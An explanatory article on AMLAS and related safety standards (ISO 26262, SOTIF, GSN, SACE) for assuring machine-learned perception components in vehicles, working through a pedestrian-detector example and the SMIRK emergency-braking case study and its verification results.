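# AMLAS and safety case patterns for machine learning in vehicles and other safety-critical systems

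## Why learned components need a different safety argument

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for arguing, with evidence, that a machine-learned part of a larger system is safe enough for its job. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), of the University of York, published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It combines a process that runs alongside development with a set of safety case patterns, which are reusable argument outlines that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers have since applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The need for such a method is easiest to see in road vehicles, which already have two detailed safety standards.

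Suppose a car uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians so that it can brake for them. One evening, a person in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van. The network does not detect the person, so the car does not brake. The camera and processor work, and the code that runs the network meets its specification. The network fails because it has never learned to recognise a person who looks like that against that background.

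### What ISO 26262 and SOTIF cover

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, 2018). Some malfunctions are random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out. Others are systematic failures, which come from a mistake in the design or code and recur whenever the same conditions do.

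Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the events that could hurt someone and rate each by its severity, by how often the car is exposed to the situation, and by its controllability, the driver's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time. (A car without a driver has no obvious score for controllability. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* to rate the car's own fallback systems as well.) The ratings lead to an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A, the least stringent, to D, which determines how rigorous the development must be. For error handling in software, for example, the standard's 2011 edition highly recommended graceful degradation at levels C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only at D.

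Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, and the requirements they derive from that goal inherit its ASIL. They refine those requirements through the architecture down to individual units of code. They then test the units, followed by each higher level in turn, which is why they draw the process as a V. An assessor can trace any safety-related function in the code back to the hazard it helps to control.

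The missed pedestrian is outside the scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2018), which explicitly excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken.

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) fills that gap. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives the inability to perceive the environment correctly as an example of what can make a fault-free system dangerous, and adds that such causes matter particularly for functions that use machine learning. The standard's central term, "functional insufficiency", covers both incorrect specifications and system elements that perform too poorly.

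An insufficiency can exist in a car for years without causing harm. It leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition, some circumstance on the road, activates it. In the example, the insufficiency is the network's weakness with dark clothing, and the triggering condition is the coat seen against the van in evening light.

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test a known hazardous scenario and then improve the system, restrict the function or hand control back to the driver. They cannot list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so they must estimate the remaining risk from them and show that it is acceptable. For a pedestrian detector, much of the difficulty comes from these unknown scenarios, because people and backgrounds vary so widely.

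### Where machine learning breaks the chain

SOTIF therefore covers the failure in the example. But the software part of ISO 26262 still applies to the network, because the network is also software in a safety-related system. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) searched the ten parts of the 2011 edition and found five places where a trained model would need different treatment from written code.

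The most serious problem is with specification. The V model assumes that someone has fully specified what each component does, so that engineers can check every refinement against the level above. For a trained model, data replaces the detailed specification, and a training set is always an incomplete sample of what the car will encounter. Engineers can write a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard, but nobody can write the next level down, the rules that define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

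Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, suspect that a complete specification of a category such as "pedestrian" is impossible in principle, because people themselves learn such categories partly from examples. Engineers use machine learning for the task because they can't write out all the rules that ordinary code would need. Developers can still write partial specifications. For instance, they can require that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall and use the rule to reject false detections. They can also specify the data and check that the set they collect covers the situations it should.

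Learned components are also harder to inspect. A reviewer can read a function in C and predict what it will do with a given input, but reading a neural network's weights, a very long list of numbers, does not show how it will respond to a new image. An assessment of one version does not carry over easily to the next, because training the same network twice on the same data can produce two models with quite different internals, even if they behave alike. Testing gives only a statistical estimate of the error rate, and the dangerous cases are often the rare ones that the data represents worst.

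Some of the standard's software techniques remain usable for trained models. Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual software units. About 40% of those 34 have no meaning for a trained model, such as a rule against reusing variable names. Many of the others carry over unchanged because they test a component from the outside, regardless of how it was built. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break links in the network or change weights at random. A code walk-through would need adapting. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over directly belong to the lower integrity levels, which leaves fewer for the highest levels.

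Drivers who overestimate an assistance system and stop paying attention create a hazard without any malfunction, which the standard's definition of a hazard leaves out. Training introduces its own kinds of fault, such as a flawed data set, but the resulting failure is still an ordinary wrong output for some input. A single network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands has no separate units to assess, so the three researchers advised against encouraging that design.

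Paterson and colleagues go further and write that the established methods for assuring software are not applicable to ML components (the trained model together with the hardware and software that run it). The 2017 count does not support a claim that strong, since more than half of the unit-level techniques still work in some form. But the link between requirement and implementation is missing, and that matters more than the percentage because the rest of the V model depends on it.

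Salay and colleagues worked from an edition that ISO replaced in 2018, but the main changes ISO lists for the new edition concern matters such as trucks, motorcycles and semiconductors, not machine learning. In a follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki adapted the standard's software part requirement by requirement for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as in its infancy. ISO did not publish its own specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, until 2024. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti still see gaps to close before such systems reach the integrity of conventional ones.

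### Safety cases and how to draw them

A developer who cannot trace every behaviour back to a specification must instead state what they claim about the system, what evidence they have, and why that evidence is enough. A safety case sets this out as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases were in use long before anyone applied them to machine learning. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require them, and Paterson and colleagues point out that engineers also turned to them when conventional software first spread quickly into safety-related systems.

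Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so many engineers draw them, usually in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, maintains GSN as a free standard. A small argument for the braking function shows how GSN works.

The top claim, which GSN calls a goal, is "The braking function is acceptably safe for pedestrians." The team breaks this claim up with the strategy below it, "Argue over each identified hazard", which leads to two narrower goals. The first, "The car does not brake hard without cause", is supported by a solution, GSN's term for a reference to evidence, which here is a report on track tests. The second is "The car brakes for a pedestrian in its path." The team has nothing to put under that goal yet, so it adds a small hollow diamond to mark the claim as undeveloped.

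Notes at the side qualify the argument. A context limits its scope, for example to city streets in daylight. An assumption is a statement the team relies on but deliberately does not support, such as "The team has identified all credible hazards." A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as an industry standard that allows arguing hazard by hazard. Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the point where they attach, but a justification applies only to the element beside it.

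The drawing is valuable largely because it makes the argument easier to challenge. If nobody on the team thought of a person lying in the road, the assumption about hazards is false, and the top claim loses its support even if every test report is accurate. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that using it does not make the argument true.

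GSN began at York in the early 1990s, in the ASAM-II project, and drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how arguments work. Tim Kelly developed it there in his doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, which is the source of the current standard's six-step method for building an argument.

A safety case pattern is a GSN argument with blanks. Curly brackets mark the words that a project must supply, as in "{Function} is acceptably safe in {environment}", and other symbols show which branches to repeat (for example, once for each hazard), which to choose between and which are optional. SCSC also wants every pattern to come with a written account of its purpose, the circumstances in which it applies and the work that remains after its use. This account matters because engineers reuse arguments even without patterns. Reuse saves effort and spreads good practice, but an argument that was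 sound for one system can be dangerous when copied to another where its assumptions fail. A pattern shows the blanks and the conditions, but it doesn't show how good the evidence is, because the diagram uses the same circle for a weak test report as for a strong one.

### The York programme, SACE and AMLAS

The University of York (2017) announced the Assuring Autonomy International Programme in November 2017, with £2 million from the university and £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds engineering research and safety work. The programme started in January 2018 under John McDermid, a software safety specialist, and was initially funded for five years. Its successor is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership between the university and the foundation. The foundation dates the whole project from 2017 to 2028 on its page *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*.

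The programme produced two main methods, which fit together. AMLAS deals with the ML component. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) deals with the whole system in its surroundings. It first appeared in July 2022, and the current version is the one by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. It has eight stages, and engineers go back to earlier ones as they learn more:

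1. **Operating context.** Define what the system will do on its own, and where and under what conditions it will do it. For a car this is the operational design domain (ODD).
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** Work out which of the system's decisions and interactions could lead to harm.
3. **Safe operating concept.** Specify how the system must behave to keep those scenarios from causing harm.
4. **Safety requirements.** Turn that concept into requirements at each level of the design.
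5. **Design.** Justify the design decisions at each level.
6. **Hazardous failures.** Look for new dangers that the design itself has introduced, and deal with them.
7. **Out-of-context operation.** Show that the system recognises the edge of its operating context and remains safe beyond it.
8. **Verification.** Gather evidence that the system meets its safety requirements.

The level of detail in the first stage matters a great deal. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues warn that "people" is too coarse a category, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. Too many categories, though, produce more combinations than anyone can analyse. SACE covers only work before deployment, considers only one autonomous system at a time, and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

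SACE stops at the requirements for subsystems. Where a component uses machine learning, AMLAS starts from the safety requirements that the system's engineers have assigned to that component and works through six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. The resulting safety case for the component becomes part of the system's safety case. AMLAS records the correctness of the assigned requirements as an assumption, in the GSN sense, and leaves the system's safety case to support it.

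AMLAS is guidance for any industry. It is not a standard, and teams do not receive a certificate for following it. It also does not set a level of acceptable risk, which has to come from domain experts or regulators. Hawkins and colleagues tell readers to use it alongside other standards and guidelines, such as SOTIF. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) lists it as industry guidance that applicants may consider when they seek approval for an aircraft system that uses machine learning.

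## How AMLAS builds the argument for a pedestrian detector

The 2021 guidance divides the work on an ML component into six stages with 17 activities. The activities use or produce 34 artefacts (documents, data sets, the model itself and the arguments about it), which Hawkins and colleagues label [A] to [HH]. At the end of each stage, the team fills in that stage's safety case pattern from the artefacts it has so far.

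*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works out the pedestrian example that the guidance uses. A self-driving car approaches a crossing on a British road in daylight, and a neural network has to find the people there in camera images. For each stage, the table lists the main evidence and the claim at the top of the pattern.

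| Stage | Main evidence | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Allocated safety requirements [E] | The ML component satisfies its allocated safety requirements (G1.1) |
| 2. ML safety requirements | ML safety requirements [H], validation results [J] | The model, as developed, satisfies the allocated safety requirements (G2.1) |
| 3. Data | Data requirements [L] and their justification [M], three data sets [N], [O], [P], validation results [S] | The data is sufficient (G3.1) |
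| 4. Learning | ML model [V], development log [U], internal test results [X] | The development of the model is sufficient (G4.1) |
| 5. Verification | Verification results [Z], verification log [AA] | The model satisfies a given ML safety requirement (G5.1) |
| 6. Deployment | Log of erroneous behaviour [DD], integration test results [FF] | The component still satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the deployed system (G6.1) |

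The stages don't follow a strict order, since the team may have to go back and collect more data or rewrite a requirement after a failed test. Paterson and colleagues keep the six stages in the 2025 journal version but use a stop-sign detector as their example. They also rebuild the last stage, which brings the totals to 18 activities and 36 artefacts.

### From the car to the model

Scoping starts from a requirement on the whole car, which must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The engineers work out what the object detector has to contribute, allowing for any backup from other parts of the car. The resulting allocated safety requirement is that, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. This requirement is not specific to machine learning and would apply equally to hand-written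 software.

Gauerhof and colleagues justify the 50 metres as the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it slows by about 20 km/h every second on a damp road. Those figures give 25 metres, because the car would stop in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h. The error is on the safe side, and the extra 25 metres would cover 1.5 seconds of processing at 60 km/h. But the component's safety case would not reveal an error that made the distance too short, because its top claim, G1.1, rests on the assumption that the allocated requirements are correct (A1.1).

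Nobody can test a network against the words "identify" and "correct position", so Stage 2 turns them into quantities that a test can measure. For the pedestrian detector, the guidance offers these illustrations:

- Each bounding box, the rectangle that the model draws around a person, is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
- The model places the person within 5 pixels of their actual position in each frame.
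- It detects people in the defined area with at least 0.93 accuracy.
- It does all this across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

The first three are performance requirements and the last is about robustness. AMLAS always demands both kinds.

The team must defend each translation, and the pattern records that defence as a justification. In the 2020 paper, the position limit was 50 centimetres on the road. A pixel covers more road when the person is further away, so the team would have to show that 5 pixels is strict enough at 50 metres. The 10% limit began as a rule for labelling the training images. Without it, a labeller could draw huge boxes that contain every pedestrian but also mark most of the free road as occupied.

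The accuracy figure is the hardest to defend. If only 5% of frames contain a pedestrian, a model that never reports anyone is right 95% of the time and exceeds the 0.93 threshold. The team would have to define the measure so that it counts missed people, and set a separate limit on false alarms. The guidance warns against relying on a single measure. It gives no basis for 0.93, and the 2020 paper instead allowed the detector to miss a person in at most one frame in five.

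Paterson and colleagues come closer to deriving their requirements. They start from the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and from the number of signs the car will encounter. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the share in which the detector must find it depends on how the decision software combines them. They don't publish the arithmetic behind their three allocated requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

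They then translate all three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common benchmark measure combines missed objects, false detections and the overlap between predicted and true boxes. A good result on one can hide a poor result on another, so the paper requires the team to show that a detector that meets the threshold also meets all three requirements. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) points out that the usual evaluation also does not separate duplicate detections of the same person from false detections scattered around the scene, although duplicates are much less of a problem for a car.

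Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, had already made a broader objection to the earlier York work that led to AMLAS. They found the pedestrian example compelling but saw no general method for getting from system requirements to component requirements. Their own template works with probabilities. For each kind of dangerous scenario, it multiplies three factors:

risk of a crash = how often the scenario occurs × how often the detector then makes a dangerous sequence of errors × how often that sequence ends in a crash

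If the system's safety case limits the total risk, a team can work backwards from that limit to the highest error rate the detector may have. AMLAS does not prescribe this method or any other. Under AMLAS, the team validates the ML safety requirements through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them.

In the diagram, the development side of G1.1 leads to G2.1, the claim that the model satisfies the allocated requirements. Two claims support it. G2.3 is the claim that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated requirements, and the validation results support it directly. G2.2 is the claim that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements. It branches into performance and robustness, and then into one copy of G5.1 for each requirement. One copy would read "The model detects people in the defined area with at least 0.93 accuracy," with the test results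 below it as evidence.

### What the data must contain

Stage 3 sets requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. Relevance means that the data resembles the inputs the component will receive in use, which for the crossing example are images of British types of crossing taken from the height of a car's camera. Completeness means that the data covers the range of conditions in the operational design domain. Accuracy mainly concerns the labels, including where to mark the position of a half-hidden pedestrian.

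Balance means that no important class or feature is too rare in the data, so equal numbers in each class aren't enough. The guidance cites a model for predicting kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

Completeness quickly becomes unmanageable because each new condition multiplies the combinations the data should cover. One example in the guidance is a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, with conditions divided into 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden). That gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and a check might find that the data contains no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination, but the team has to identify the missing ones and explain why they do not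 endanger the system.

Public data sets can fall well short of a detector's requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a set of driving videos, against their requirements for the crossing. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and contained no fog and no running pedestrians. In most images the people were much closer than 50 metres. A trial network trained on JAAD had an average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Distant people look smaller, so the network did worst at the distances where the car most needs early warning.

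The team collects three separate data sets. Developers train and tune the model on the development data, then compare finished candidates on the internal test data. Other people gather the verification data, which the developers don't see until they consider a model ready for release. Otherwise, a developer who knew that the set contained, for example, a man in a dark coat beside a van could train the model to pass that image without making it better at detecting other people in dark clothing.

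Those who gather verification data should try to break the model with difficult but realistic cases. The 2021 guidance nevertheless applies the same data requirements to all three data sets. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues stated that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because it should over-represent hard cases. This emphasis makes sense for finding faults, but the resulting score does not estimate how often the model will fail on ordinary roads.

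### Training the model and trusting the evidence

In Stage 4, the developers choose a type of model, train many candidates and record the reasons for their decisions in the development log. Several candidates may pass the internal tests. Paterson and colleagues would then compare how many signs each candidate misses and how many it falsely detects, and choose a model that no other candidate beats on both measures.

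The arguments about data and training attach to G2.2 at assurance claim points, outside the direct line from G2.2 to G5.1. AMLAS draws these points as small black squares. Each one marks something the claim refers to, such as the data or the model, that a reader could reasonably doubt, and links to a separate argument for trusting it. The main argument is that the model meets its requirements, and the attached arguments give reasons to believe the evidence for that. If the data turns out to have been labelled carelessly, for example, the test results may still look excellent, but they lose their value as evidence.

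*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to pedestrian recognition with six such points. Two belong to the safety case for the whole system and concern whether the assumptions about the environment and the other components hold, and whether the performance targets are strict enough. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the evidence from the tests.

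They also showed why a good test score may need this extra support. Feature maps are internal parts of a network that respond to particular patterns, and the researchers found ten that were sensitive to a pedestrian's lower body. These responded in 80% to 85% of cases when the lower body was visible, but in only 5% to 25% when it was masked. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on legs, which matters when a parked car hides the legs of someone stepping out from behind it. A team that knows about the dependence can add suitable test images or retrain the network.

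### Testing, proof or both

The verification pattern requires each ML safety requirement to be supported by testing, formal verification, or both. Tests can show that the model meets the requirement on the verification data, while formal verification can prove mathematically that the model has some precisely stated property. The team must justify its choice and show that the people checking the model were sufficiently independent of its developers.

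The patterns don't specify how much test data is enough. Salay and colleagues' 2021 template partly addresses this by adding a margin for sampling error. Suppose a model misses 7% of 1,000 representative test images. At 99% confidence the margin is 2.58 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the true miss rate could be as high as 9.1%. A detector that has to find 93% of pedestrians must therefore score better than 93% in the test. The formula doesn't work for a deliberately difficult data set, so a team may also need a representative one.

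A proof covers every input within the range it describes, including inputs that nobody collected. For images, though, that range is often hard to relate to road conditions. A proof that the answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 reveals little about how the detector will perform in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert, a tool that replaces arbitrary pixel changes with a mathematical model of fog, and illustrate how a team could find the fog density at which the stop-sign detector drops below its required score. They add that many networks in industrial use are too large for current proof methods. Testing will therefore provide most of the evidence for a camera-based pedestrian detector.

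The journal version adds a claim here, G5.9, that the test data is sufficient to verify what the requirement was meant to achieve. This matters because a model can pass every test on a set that contains no distant pedestrians at dusk.

### Deployment and the model that is right 80% of the time

In Stage 6, the team installs the model on the car's hardware, connects it to the camera and the braking software, and tests the result in operational scenarios such as stopping at a red light. The car must also check that the assumptions behind the model still hold. If the developers assumed daylight, for instance, the car measures the light and returns control to a driver when it gets too dark.

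The system also has to remain safe when the model makes mistakes. In the guidance's example, a pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate but cannot achieve that on every frame, so the system takes a series of frames and accepts the answer that most of them give. The guidance does not calculate the benefit. If the model is right on 80% of frames and its errors are independent, the chance that at least three frames out of five are right is

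10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

If the frames were independent, the vote would raise 80% to 94.2%, and fifteen frames would raise it to 99.6%. Consecutive frames are not independent. The camera in the crossing example takes 30 images a second, so five frames last a sixth of a second, in which a car at 60 km/h moves less than three metres. The dark coat, the van and the evening light are the same in all five.

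Suppose instead that in 10% of encounters something about the person makes the model wrong in every frame, and that its other errors are independent. If the model is still right on 80% of frames overall, a vote over five frames is right only 89% of the time, and adding more frames cannot raise that above 90%. If every error lasts through all five frames, voting does not improve accuracy at all.

Salay and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of a dangerous sequence separately for each cause. In their example of a car misjudging the position of oncoming traffic, they treat errors from rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, whereas errors from the other car's reflective surface persist. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that losing an object for a long interval may matter more than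 the average error. In their simulation, the overall share of missed detections and the typical length of each gap can vary separately.

Whether a car crashes can depend on how many frames in a row its detector misses an object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and calculates that five more misses lead to a collision. If errors were independent and the miss rate were 20%, the chance of missing the object in all 14 frames of a given run would be about one in six billion. But at 30 frames a second, a single cause lasting just under half a second could produce all 14 misses.

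The 2020 paper allows no more than one miss in five frames. If that limit applies to every run of five, it is safer than an average detection rate of 80%, because the majority would always be right. But Gauerhof and colleagues had no way to test their network against it. A team that wants to claim a benefit from voting needs labelled video sequences and has to measure how long the misses last.

Monitoring could help with persistent misses, but a missed pedestrian produces no warning because the rest of the car receives no object. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor for a laser-based detector that tracks simple statistics of the network's internal activity over time. This monitor distinguished failures better than a matched monitor that used single frames. The study is preliminary and offers the method as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

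### What the component's safety case leaves open

AMLAS deliberately leaves several claims open. Besides the assumption about the allocated requirements (A1.1), the guidance does not develop two claims in the verification pattern. The first is that the test platform is sufficiently like the one in the car (G5.6). The second is that the formal model sufficiently represents both the learned model and its surroundings (G5.8). In the fog example, somebody still has to show that the mathematical model of fog resembles real fog on a road. The guidance also develops only part of the claim that the component will continue to meet its requirements in operation (G6.3). It covers monitoring and safe responses, but refers readers elsewhere for evidence from the car's actual behaviour.

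The journal version narrows the gap over test platforms by adding a Stage 6, which requires the team to list its assumptions about the hardware, software and environment, check the real platform against them and rerun tests on it. These checks can matter even when the processor is as planned. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, which may make the detector worse.

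The pattern still includes little evidence from operation. G6.3 is now a claim about integration testing. A new claim, G6.4, is that a process throughout the system's life will manage any violated assumptions, but the pattern provides no evidence to support it. The diagram also now omits the 2021 claims about detecting and responding to erroneous outputs, although the text still calls for monitoring and recovery.

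Paterson and colleagues reply that safety is a property of the whole system, so the system's safety case must supply what the component's case assumes. They point teams to SACE or SOTIF for this. This is a good answer for A1.1 because the braking distance, the car's speed and the acceptable number of missed pedestrians are facts or decisions about the car, and an argument about a neural network could not establish them.

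This answer is weaker for G5.6 and G5.8, which concern the quality of the component's own evidence. Paterson and colleagues also list as open questions how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective. These questions belong to Stages 2 and 3 of AMLAS. A system's safety case can include a limit on missed pedestrians, but the team building the detector still has to show why 0.93, on a particular set of images, is enough to meet it.

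## SMIRK: a complete safety case for an emergency braking system

The York papers illustrate AMLAS with selected pieces of a pedestrian or stop-sign detector. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the whole method. They built an emergency braking system called SMIRK, produced all 34 artefacts for its ML component, and published the safety case with the code and data. They believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of its creators, although they invited the York researchers to run a workshop for the team. A journal version followed in 2023.

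### One road and one pedestrian

SMIRK assists a human driver on country roads. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a neural network that finds and labels objects in a single pass. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object looks like anything in the training data. A few hand-written rules then check for implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

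The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike the training data. SMIRK uses this error for OOD detection and does not brake for an object that fails the check, to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. The check can only cancel detections, so it cannot find a person whom YOLOv5 has missed, and if it wrongly rejects a real person, SMIRK will not brake for them.

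All of the work on SMIRK takes place in a commercial driving simulator. The operational design domain is a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements.

The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures, and the team recorded each one in the same 616 scenarios, varying the person's speed, direction and distance. It also recorded five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, to stand for objects that should not trigger the brakes. Because images of the same figure look so alike, the team divided the data by figure:

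- **Development data:** a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes, a businessman and a cylinder.
- **Internal test data:** a casually dressed woman, a man in business casual clothes, a sphere and a cone.
- **Verification data:** a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

This makes the verification test demanding, because none of its pedestrian figures appear in the development data. It also means that the development data contains no children or construction workers. The team's completeness requirement calls for every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, and only the three sets together meet it. The team also checked the balance of men, women and children only across the whole collection. It had modelled that mix on fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with more women to reduce gender bias.

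### Combining SOTIF with AMLAS

The team started with a prototype, then used SOTIF to draw up the first system requirements and held a hazard analysis workshop. The workshop identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, where the car brakes for no reason, can also be fatal, for instance if another car is close behind, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it.

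Each hazard led to one main ML safety requirement. SMIRK must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject false detections of objects that do not resemble the training data.

From there Borg and colleagues followed both processes at once and found them compatible. They used SOTIF to analyse the sensors, software and brakes as one system, and AMLAS to determine what evidence the ML component needed. When testing revealed a weakness, they followed the SOTIF procedure of modifying the function and repeating the cycle. For example, the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at very close range, so the team turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

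Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification. Each read the documents alone before they met to compare findings. The inspections served as AMLAS evidence and also improved the content, because the reviewers added requirements that SMIRK must find people regardless of size and appearance.

The safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces. On the project's page, RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK's code, assumes that the surrounding development meets ISO 26262 and does not try to show that it does.

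The partners divided the work to keep verification independent. The engineering company Semcon led the development of the ML model with support from RISE. Engineers from another company, Infotiv, who had not taken part in the development, led the verification. The final system tests were less independent, because three of the paper's authors, from RISE and Semcon, decided together that SMIRK had passed the tests of its two main requirements.

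### Verification results

The verification data consists of 208,884 images, 97% of which show a pedestrian. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. The table gives the results for the four requirements that OOD detection affects most, with the limits the team applied.

| Requirement | Limit applied | Detector alone | With OOD detection |
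|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of images, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians as a share of images, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the third requirement, with 330 false positives within 80 metres. OOD detection cut these to 23, well under the limit, and almost all the false positives it removed came from basic shapes. But it also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra misses for every false positive removed. Every figure in the last column is still within its limit, and the verification team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

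### Where the extra misses fell

OOD detection added 2,762 misses, and the results Borg and colleagues publish for each group of pedestrians show that these were distributed very unevenly. Misses rose from 74 to 87 for the adult woman, from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child, and from 54 to 2,600 for the adult man. Most of the child's misses were beyond 80 metres. The man accounts for 2,546 of the extra misses, or 92%, and the only man in the verification data is the construction worker.

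The paper does not comment on this. A likely cause is that the autoencoder learned what people look like from three figures in casual or office clothes, and a construction worker looks different.

All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres. The paper does not give the number of construction worker images in that range, but it should be close to the number for the child, because each type of person went through the same scenarios. The child's set has 30,731 images within 50 metres, and 28,964 of them show the child. By these counts, SMIRK misses the construction worker in about 8.3% of all images within 50 metres, which is the measure the team used, and in about 8.8% of the images that show him. Either rate would exceed the 7% limit if the limit applied to each type of person.

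It applies only to the average, which the two other figures bring down to 3.2%. The requirement to find people regardless of appearance should have revealed the problem, but it sets no numerical limit, so no test result could clearly violate it.

The structure of the argument also helped to hide the problem. SMIRK's safety case deals with missed pedestrians and ghost braking in separate branches, and OOD detection is the evidence in the ghost-braking branch. No claim addresses how OOD detection affects missed pedestrians. The requirements conflict for the construction worker, since the first requires SMIRK to detect him and the second requires it to reject him because he does not resemble the training data.

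The team looked for weak groups and singled out children as "the most troublesome slice of data". It checked them separately and showed that the results for children met the limits. Its log of erroneous behaviour lists children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the construction worker. Yet with OOD detection switched on, the average precision, a combined score for missed and false detections, was lower for the construction worker (0.974) than for children (0.987).

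The team could have defended this trade-off by arguing that a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but can do little about ghost braking, so it may be reasonable to accept several extra misses to avoid one false alarm. It would still have to say how many, and why it is acceptable for nearly all of them to involve the same kind of person. Outsiders can raise this question only because the team published such detailed results.

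### System tests

The team then tested the complete system in the simulator. The conditions it chose for pedestrians, such as starting position, speed and angle, can be combined in 2,430 ways. The team selected 25 scenarios that together include every pair of conditions, added 13 scenarios with basic shapes, and repeated them all with random changes of up to 10%.

In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK started braking at the first frame in which the radar predicted a collision within four seconds. It never braked for a basic shape. Two of the 25 scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres from the car, which slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 metres per second to 15.99 before impact.

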